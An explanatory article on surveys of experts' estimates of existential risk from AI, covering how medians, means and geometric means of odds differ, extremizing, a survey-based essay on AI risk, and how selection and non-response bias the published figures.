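# Group estimates of existential risk from AI: why averages differ from individual answers, and how to read small staff surveys

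## The surveys and the figures they report

A group estimate of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a single figure that summarises many people's answers when asked how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. A person's own answer is informally called their p(doom). Companies, research institutes and conference organisers collect these answers, and journalists report the resulting figure as what experts think.

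The figures are hard to reconcile. Researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median answer of 5% in 2023. Staff of Conjecture, an AI safety company, gave 70% that year. People attending a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave 25%, but they were asked about risk from all causes, not only AI.

Individual answers are even further apart. In 2021 David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the case for AI risk, estimated the risk at 0.00002% by 2070. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and calls that number absurdly high, according to the Czech site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí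 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Such conditions get lost easily. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts several years off the deadline. It also attributes the estimate to more than one Anthropic researcher.

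### Terms

In these surveys, a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the event will not happen) to 1, or 100% (certainty that it will). Nobody can compute it from past cases, because there are none. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

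Odds express the same belief as a ratio. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 25% means odds of 1 to 3 and 75% means 3 to 1. Odds are most useful near 0% and 100%. For example, moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1.

The survey's organizers then combine the answers into one figure, the aggregate, which is usually the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted). Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 25.6%, and a newspaper could accurately report either as the group's average.

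### Six surveys compared

Three of the surveys below are small-group surveys, which have at most a few dozen respondents, usually from one organisation, event or professional circle. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. He published the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Conjecture (2023) polled its employees. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, polled its attendees.

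The other three surveys are larger or more formal. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have recently published at major AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people chosen for a measured record of accurate forecasts, and paid them to persuade one another. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions in successive waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting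 Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of wave 9.

| Survey | Who was asked | Answers | Date | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | May 2021 | The future's value is drastically less than it could have been, because (a) humanity did too little technical AI safety research, or (b) AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | None | (a) 20%, (b) 30% | (a) about 30%, (b) about 40% |
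| Conjecture | Its own staff | 23 (22 per question) | April 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, (a) because humans cannot control AI, or (b) through AI in any way, misuse included | None | (a) 70%, (b) 80% | (a) 59%, (b) 71% |
| Summit on Existential Security | Attendees | 59 | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
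| AI Impacts, third round (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at six AI venues | 2,704 on this question | October 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, given high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% | 9% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (figures from Grace and colleagues) | Superforecasters; AI experts; nuclear and biological risk experts; general existential-risk experts | 88 superforecasters, 59 subject experts, 15 general experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%; AI experts 3%; nuclear and biological risk experts 2%; general experts 4.75% | – |
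| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, wave 9 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts (the panel's superforecasters and public not shown) | Not stated | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

The medians in the table refer to different events. The panel's event is much milder than extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count. Bensinger's event is broader in a different way. One of his respondents pointed out that the wording would cover even a future far better than the present, if that future could have been drastically better still, and "split the difference" between that reading and outright disaster.

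Answers within one survey can vary as much as results do between surveys. On Bensinger's second question, one person answered 0.02 and another 0.96. Those are odds of 1 to 49 and 24 to 1, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even though the respondents work on the same problem and several work for the same few organisations.

AI Impacts has run its survey again since the round in the table, and its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers collected the answers to the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its general question was about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023, the same question drew a median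 of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents, figures repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled between the two rounds while the mean rose by about two percentage points, so writers can make researchers seem more or less alarmed by choosing which figure to report.

### From a population to a published figure

Between a population of people with opinions and a printed percentage lie six steps, and each of them can move the result.

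1. Somebody decides who belongs to the group. Bensinger first meant to survey only technical safety researchers at five organisations, then took a colleague's advice and added strategy researchers and a funder, Open Philanthropy. A change of this kind need not matter. AI Impacts went from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held opinions similar to those of authors from the old ones.

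2. Somebody invites people, often fewer or other people than the definition covers. Bensinger reached five of his seven groups through a contact at each organisation. The contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel of 85 people and told them to answer only if they fitted the description, which is one reason why his total of 117 recipients is a guess.

3. Some of the invited people reply. About 38% of Bensinger's recipients did. In AI Impacts' fourth round 2,052 replies came back from 19,874 invitations, roughly 10%, and Portfolio reports that 1,580 respondents remained once the researchers had removed people invited by mistake. The Summit's 59 are the attendees who answered and also agreed to have their answers made public.

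4. The respondents read a question and decide what it means. Adding misuse to the question raised Conjecture's median from 70% to 80%. Interpretation can do more than that without any change of wording. A respondent who gave Bensinger a probability of 0.5 explained that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%.

5. They arrive at a number. Some have a worked-out view and others produce a figure on the spot, perhaps with someone else's figure in mind. Many of Bensinger's respondents called their probabilities uncertain or unstable, or thought that they might give different ones after more reflection. The form of the answer also matters, since a person who ticks a box marked 40–60% gives less information than one who types 43.

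6. Somebody combines the numbers. For the Summit the choice between median and mean is a choice between 25% and 34%. At Conjecture it runs the other way, 70% against 59%, because there a minority of low answers pulls the mean down.

A difference between two published figures rarely comes from a single step. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers that the audience of an event at Harvard University gave to an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains a good part of the gap. But the organisers had also added words to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the two surveys. The two means don't show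 how much each of these factors contributed.

The distortions do not all push estimates higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AI that could match people across most kinds of work, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. However, researchers who are optimistic about capabilities are not necessarily optimistic about safety, and expecting powerful systems soon may make them more worried.

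### Three readings of an aggregate

An aggregate is most simply read as a report of what a particular group believed at a particular time. Read this way, Conjecture's 70% and AI Impacts' 5% can both be correct, because they describe different people. Such a report could be wrong if some members of the group did not answer or misread the question. One Conjecture employee gave a higher probability to losing control of AI than to AI catastrophe of any kind, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Errors like this are worth checking for in a group of only 22.

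A headline that begins "AI researchers think" makes a larger claim, because it treats the aggregate as an estimate of what a wider profession believes. That requires the respondents to resemble the people who were never asked or never replied. AI Impacts has the best case that they do. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers in the 2023 round and found most of them similar. Even so, the fourth round probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The Summit and Conjecture figures have no comparable support. If 5%, 25% and 70% were all meant as estimates of the same profession's median on the same question, at least two of them would be badly wrong.

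Some readers take the figure as an estimate of the risk itself, the number they should use when deciding what to do. This requires the respondents to represent their profession and their beliefs to be accurate, but there is no record of past successes and failures on this question to check those beliefs against. Grace and colleagues, who had more respondents than anyone before them, write that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though they regard them as one useful piece of evidence.

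The tournament shows why a larger sample would not settle how likely extinction is. Its AI experts gave a median about eight times that of its superforecasters. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for the two medians, found by repeatedly resampling the answers, of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These intervals describe how precisely the tournament measured each group's opinion. Ten times as many participants would make them much narrower, but a reader would still have to decide which group, if either, knows the likelihood of extinction.

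## How the averaging rule changes the result

Researchers who combine forecasts often prefer the geometric mean of odds to the mean or the median. The three rules differ mainly in how much very low or very high answers change the result, and surveys about AI risk get many of both.

### Three rules and ten answers

Call the answers p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, where n is the number of people. The mean is then:

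mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median of an even number of answers is halfway between the two in the middle.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert each answer to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). Multiply all the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o)

Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Neyman and Roughgarden call this logarithmic pooling in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, and call the ordinary mean the linear pool.

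Suppose ten people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The first row of the table shows the average each rule gives. In the other rows, one person has given a much more extreme answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 31.3% | 15% | 20.9% |
| 0.0001% in place of 1% | 31.2% | 15% | 9.5% |
| 99.9999% in place of 95% | 31.8% | 15% | 43.9% |

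The median doesn't change because the lowest answer is still the lowest. The mean falls by only about 0.1 percentage points because 1% and 0.0001% are less than one point apart, and that difference is divided by ten. But the person's odds fall from 1:99 to about 1:1,000,000, a factor of about 10,000. The tenth root of 10,000 is about 2.5, so the group's odds fall by a factor of 2.5. The problem is worst in the smallest surveys. In a group of 59, the same change would lower the group's odds by only about a seventh.

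Answers this extreme do occur. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is five times smaller than the one in the example.

An answer of exactly 0 is worse still. Its odds are zero, so the product is zero and the group's answer is 0%, whatever the other nine people think. If somebody else answers 100%, the calculation has no result. Pettigrew and Weisberg state in *Geometric Pooling* that, for two people, the rule works only if there is at least one outcome that both consider possible.

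Analysts therefore replace zeros with a small number, and their choice affects the average. If the lowest of the ten answers had been 0, the average would be 20.9% after replacing it with 1%, 17.3% with 0.1%, and 9.5% with 0.0001%. Most people who type 0 probably mean "negligible", but the analyst still can't tell from that which replacement to use.

### Skew and clusters in the surveys

At the Summit on Existential Security, the mean estimate was 34% and the median was 25%. Nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more, and they account for at least 10.7 of the mean's 34 points. The gap was wider on AI Impacts' general question in 2023, where the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Half of those researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

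At Conjecture, the mean was 59%, lower than the median of 70%. The largest group of employees answered between 60% and 80%, and only a few answered higher. The mean was lower partly because answers can't exceed 100%. With a median of 70%, an answer can be up to 70 points below the median but only 30 points above it. With a median of 5%, an answer can be up to 95 points above but only 5 points below. Means therefore tend to be below the median in worried groups and above it in unworried groups, so comparing means makes the groups look closer together than comparing medians.

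News reports often don't say which average they use. The 5% in the headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is a median, and the mean was 9%.

The mean has one practical advantage when a survey divides a risk into parts, as Conjecture's did. If the same people had answered both questions, the 12-point difference between the means would be the average probability they gave to catastrophes other than loss of control. The 10-point difference between the medians might not be the median probability they gave to those catastrophes.

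All three rules can mislead when answers form two clusters. If five people say 5% and five say 85%, the mean and the median are both 45%, and the geometric mean of odds is 35%. Nobody gave an answer close to these figures. The median is also unstable, because an eleventh answer would move it to 5% or 85%, or would itself become the median if it fell between them. Conjecture staff's answers showed a mild form of this clustering when they forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Most said either 2030 or 2035.

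### Disagreement and uncertainty

The spread of a survey's answers measures how much people disagree, which can be very different from how unsure each person is. Conjecture asked its staff for a range of dates for AGI. Their middle estimates all fell between 2027 and 2035, but the dates by which they were 75% sure AGI would exist ran from 2029 to 2300. A reader who saw only the middle estimates could conclude that the staff had narrowed the date to within eight years, when some of them thought AGI might take centuries.

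For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, a person's probability already reflects their uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks the risk is either 1% or 49%, depending on which of two theories is true, and finds the theories equally plausible. Their probability is 25%. Another person might answer 25% because they have only one theory and it implies 25%. The survey records the same answer for both, although the first person could learn something that changed their estimate a lot.

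The standard deviation of the Summit's answers, 24 points, measures how much the 59 respondents disagreed, not the margin of error on the risk. If all of them had answered 34%, it would be zero, however little they knew.

### The dispute over which rule to use

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. One of his reasons was that, when forecasters agree on how strong new evidence is, the result is the same whether they update before or after their forecasts are combined. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%. Both then see evidence they consider four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four, so Ana moves to 30.8% and Ben to 80%. The geometric mean of odds of their new answers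 is 57.1%. Combining their old answers first gives 25%, and updating that on the evidence also gives 57.1%. The arithmetic mean lacks this property, giving 55.4% if Ana and Ben update first and 63.2% if their answers are combined first.

This is less decisive than it looks, because the evidence also bears on whom to trust. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Ben should then have expected it with probability 50%, and Ana with probability 26%. If their weights change in that proportion once the evidence appears, the weighted mean of their new answers is 63.2%, the same result as averaging their original answers and then updating. So the mean is also consistent, provided that people gain weight for having expected what happened. Neither kind of consistency matters much for a survey taken only once.

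Sevilla also argues that the mean discards information from extreme answers. Neyman and Roughgarden give the case of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The mean is about 25%, and would still be about 25% if the first expert had said 0.001%. The geometric mean of odds is about 3%. They defend the lower figure by assuming that both experts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 0.1% chance happen one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1%, but may say 50% with no evidence at all. The argument is sound if the assumption holds, but nobody can check whether people who give extinction a 0.1% chance are calibrated about it.

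The best evidence in the dispute comes from forecasting platforms. On about 850 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site where the public makes forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.) In a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions by Satopää and colleagues, the geometric mean of odds also did better than the other two. But this evidence is about questions that settle within a few years, answered by people who can learn from their mistakes. The effect is also modest. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's Brier score on Metaculus by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds did.

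The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Its first objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it can break the rule that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, add up to 100%. For example, if exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others, the geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, so the total is 100%.

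Defenders of the rule say the three figures should be scaled up until they add to 1, which is how Pettigrew and Weisberg define it. The group's probability for A then depends on whether the survey asked about B and C separately. A survey that asked only about extinction could report a different extinction risk from one that asked separately about extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, even if the respondents' beliefs were identical.

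*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a more important objection, about where the disagreement comes from. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. One of them has the right model of the problem and the other has nothing to add, but nobody can tell which is which. Each figure is equally likely to be the right one to use, so the right answer is their mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low. Sevilla accepts this exception and recommends the mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions.

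The exception matters for decisions. Suppose the same person, torn between a theory that implies 1% and one that implies 49%, is estimating the chance of winning a bet that pays $80 if won and costs $20 if lost. At the mean, 25%, the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. At the geometric mean of odds, about 9%, it appears to lose $11 on average, so someone who used that figure would repeatedly turn down good bets.

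The mean is also the right rule, or nearly right, in some cases where people have different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who watch separate tosses of the same coin and then predict the next one. If one sees 10 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 50 in 100, they will give heads probabilities of about 10% and 50%. Together they have seen 60 heads in 200 tosses, or 30%, which is the mean of their predictions. The geometric mean of odds would give 25%. Neither person predicted 30%, so an average can be a good summary even when nobody in the group gave that answer.

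The third objection is about unreliable answers. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but log odds have no limits, so one careless person can move the geometric mean of odds as far as they like, as in the second row of the table above. The mean protects against that, but one high answer can dominate it when the others are tiny. A commenter on the essay showed this with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million.

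Another commenter gave a different example with the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and guess 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Only the tenth person's estimate is worth using here, and even the mean is too low. Since the ten numbers are the same in both examples, no rule that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

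Answers about AI risk are probably more like the case of rival models than like forecasts on Metaculus. People who say 2% and people who say 80% have often read the same arguments but disagree about which picture of advanced AI is correct. That favours the mean for anyone who wants a probability to act on and has no reason to trust one camp more than the other. The median better describes a typical member of the group, and one odd answer can't easily distort it. Sevilla recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of answers. This adds one line to a survey's results and makes the choice between mean and median much less important for readers.

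### Extremizing

Forecasters sometimes extremize the combined figure, which means moving it further from 50%. They usually do this by raising the group's odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, the 20.9% from the ten answers becomes 11.9%.

Raising the averaged odds to a power makes sense when people have separate evidence, because their combined estimate should then move further than any average allows. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple example. Two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence worth 3 to 1, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the combined answer should be 10%. All three averages give 25%, while squaring the odds gives exactly 10%.

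Now suppose the same two experts both start at 10% and arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence worth 3 to 1 in favour, and the combined answer should be 50%. The usual version of extremizing would move the estimate the wrong way, from 25% to 10%, because it pushes away from 50%. The adjustment should push away from the experts' starting point instead. For questions on Metaculus, a forecaster can estimate this baseline from how often past questions resolved "yes", about 36% of the time. Nobody has a comparable figure for extinction, and much of the disagreement about extinction is over the starting point.

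Choosing d is also a problem. Satopää and colleagues found that the best value for their data was between 1.16 and 3.92, but they could find it only after the outcomes were known. On Metaculus, under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, a power of 2.5 gave worse results than no adjustment, while 1.5 gave better ones. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden later derived a value from theory, about 1.73 for large groups, and it did well on 899 Metaculus questions. Their derivation assumes that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before, and Neyman cautioned that the best value has to come from data. Metaculus users have also become less underconfident since 2020, so extremizing has less to correct.

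Extremizing is justified when a group has a record of being too cautious, or when its members clearly hold separate evidence and a sensible baseline exists. A survey of colleagues on existential risk meets none of these conditions. The colleagues share much of their information, and there is no record of whether they are too cautious or too confident.

### Dissolving AI risk

A 2022 essay shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the way answers are summarized. The Future Fund, a philanthropy, had offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It put the chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe at about 15%, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. Froolow, a writer with a background in health economics, entered *Dissolving AI Risk*, which put the risk from out-of-control AI at 1.6%.

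The number came from a survey of 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Froolow used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, such as strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of system and failure to stop it once it seeks power. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Froolow instead had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times.

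More than half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. One low answer is enough to produce a low result, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and used the geometric mean of odds as the headline figure. The ordinary mean of the results was 9.6%.

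The main objection, which Froolow called the strongest against the method, is that it mixes different people's answers when each person's answers belong together. If Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. They have different views of the whole problem, and if Bjorn is right about the first step, he is more likely to be right about the rest. The random draws ignore this and mostly produce combinations that neither of them would accept, nearly all of which give a low overall risk.

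Froolow responded by multiplying each respondent's own six answers, with no mixing. That gives four possible summaries of the same survey:

| How the six steps were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn at random from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The highest figure is almost eleven times the lowest and slightly above the Future Fund's own estimate. Mixing the answers explains some of the gap, but the averaging rule explains more. It changes the result by a factor of 6 in the first row and 7.5 in the second. If the essay had used the mean, it would have given the fund much less reason to change its mind, or none.

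Froolow argued in defence that the distribution mattered more than the headline figure, because a fund should plan differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. That would be good advice if the 5,000 results described possible worlds, but they describe combinations of 42 people's opinions. A fund that gives each person's opinion equal weight and needs a single probability to decide what to spend should use the mean.

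## Who is asked and who replies

No method of averaging can fill in the answers of people who never took the survey. Froolow's 42 respondents read websites where people discuss AI risk, and they cared enough to fill in a survey about it. People who had looked into the subject and found it unconvincing were less likely to be on those sites. Statisticians call this a selection effect: the way people came to be included made them different from the group that readers take the result to describe.

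### Four stages of selection

People's beliefs influence where they choose to work, so selection begins long before anyone sends a survey invitation. Someone who puts the risk at 40% has a far stronger reason to apply to an AI safety organisation than someone who puts it at 0.1%. In AI research as a whole, the effect may be the opposite, since people who expect the field to end in disaster might stay out of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as one reason AI researchers' estimates could be too low.

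After people are hired, some leave because their views change. A safety researcher who comes to think the danger is small will probably find other work, and an employee of an AI company who comes to think it is large may resign. In both cases, those who remain agree with each other more than the original hires did.

Survey organisers use different criteria to choose whom to invite. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the organiser emailed 1,090 people with either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one accepted paper. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six publication venues AI Impacts used to select people leave out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

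Finally, some of the invited people reply, about one in ten in the case of the 1,090.

The effects of the four stages multiply. Suppose one in ten of the people who could have entered a field are worried about AI (odds of 1:9). Suppose also that worried people are three times as likely as others to enter the field, 1.5 times as likely to stay, twice as likely to be invited and 1.5 times as likely to reply. Together, these factors multiply the odds by 13.5, giving 1.5:1, so 60% of the respondents are worried.

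Whether that 60% is misleading depends on whose views it is taken to represent. A company that wants to know what its employees think can ignore the first two stages, because it is asking only about the people who joined and stayed. Anyone who takes the figure as the view of informed people in general has to consider all four. A high response rate helps only with the last stage, so even if every employee answers, the staff can be a very biased sample of the people who have studied the question.

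### Bensinger's survey

Bensinger's 2021 survey documents the last two stages in unusual detail. It grew out of an argument on an online forum, where he had criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI disasters. He quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. He ran the survey partly to test that prediction.

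The first question in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* was about a drastic loss of future value from not enough technical AI safety research, and the second was about such a loss from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. A note defined "enough" research as a huge effort, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built advanced AI.

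Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, so he reached at least some former employees whom a staff survey would miss. For OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he asked a representative to forward the survey to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The Oxford representative sent it to a fairly large group and thought five to eight of them might not really fit that description. The Berkeley representative reported the number of recipients from memory.

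After 23 days he had 44 replies, with means of about 0.3 and 0.4 and medians of 0.2 and 0.3. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, but 17 gave no affiliation, and some of them may have worked there.

Bensinger's prediction failed. Of the 19 respondents who said they worked at one of the five organisations and did safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. Among technical safety researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. If the true share had been 80% and the 19 had been a random sample, a result of 11 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. Bensinger attributed part of the miss to changes in the field since 2017 and said it also cast some doubt on his original claim. The miss is also weak evidence against the suspicion that a worried organiser gets the answers he expects.

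He also warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that respondents who knew his high estimate, or knew that he worked at MIRI, might have adjusted theirs. He checked whether his colleagues had replied at a higher rate than others. They made up 17 of the roughly 117 recipients (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%), about one person more than their share of the recipients.

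One extra MIRI respondent made little difference to the mean, even though MIRI staff gave much higher answers. Their mean on the second question was 80%, against 28% for the 22 people who named another employer. Cutting MIRI's weight from 19% to 15% would lower the mean of the two groups' 27 answers by about two percentage points, from 37% to 35%. If Bensinger had not invited MIRI staff, that mean would have been 28%. His choice of whom to invite therefore affected the mean several times as much as the uneven response rates he checked for.

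Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time, but only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The mean answer was 23% and the median 10%, even though the question also counted catastrophes from AI misuse, which should have raised the answers. The researchers also worded the question differently and had respondents choose from a list of percentages, so the make-up of the two groups is probably only part of why the results differ.

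### How much the missing answers could matter

About 73 of the people who received Bensinger's survey did not reply. The safest way to account for them is to calculate the result twice, first assuming they all gave the lowest possible answer and then the highest, and see how much it changes.

On the second question the 44 answers average about 0.4, so they add up to 17.6. If all 73 missing people would have said 0, the mean for the 117 is 17.6 / 117, or 15%. If all of them would have said 100%, it is 90.6 / 117, or 77%. Without an assumption about the missing people, nobody can narrow the mean any further than that. In general, if a share r of the invited people reply and their mean answer is m, then:

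r × m ≤ mean of everyone invited ≤ r × m + (1 − r)

Whatever people answered, the two limits are 1 − r apart, where r is the response rate. A larger survey therefore narrows the gap only if a larger share of people reply. The limits are 62 percentage points apart for Bensinger's survey and 85 for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 63 times as many replies but a response rate of only 15%.

The 44 replies Bensinger received put no limits on the median for all 117 recipients, which is the 59th answer in order. If the other 73 people would all have said 0%, the median would be 0%, and if they would all have said 100%, it would be 100%. The data can limit the median only when more than half of the invited people reply. A single odd answer hardly moves a median, but missing answers can still move it a long way.

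The 73 people who did not reply work on AI risk, so it is implausible that all of them would have answered 0. A more plausible assumption might be that their mean answer would have been within 20 points of the respondents' mean, which would put the mean for everyone asked between 28% and 52%. But the 20 points is a judgement, and nothing in the survey supports it over 10 or 30.

Another approach is to estimate how much the result would change if worried people were more likely to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this for AI Impacts' 2023 survey in the comments on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He pointed out that if such people were three times as likely as others to answer, the true share would be only about 20%. A share of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and dividing those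 odds by three gives 2 to 9, or about 18%.

Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and the largest measured differences, such as between academia and industry, were factors of about 1.5. A factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share between roughly 30% and 50%. Another commenter was less reassured. She noted that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and that a friend who taught computer science thought the results did not match what colleagues said in conversation.

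The same method shows that AI Impacts' median of 5% is less secure than the size of the survey suggests. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up less than half of those invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. A bias of this size might lower the median to 2% or 3%, but not to one in a million.

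### Attempts to find out what non-respondents think

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the response rate for each group:

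| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

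The people at the conferences knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted those events. They replied far more often than the Greek researchers, and their estimates were about three times as high. The overall mean was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower it to about 12%, even if those who didn't reply agreed with those in their group who did.

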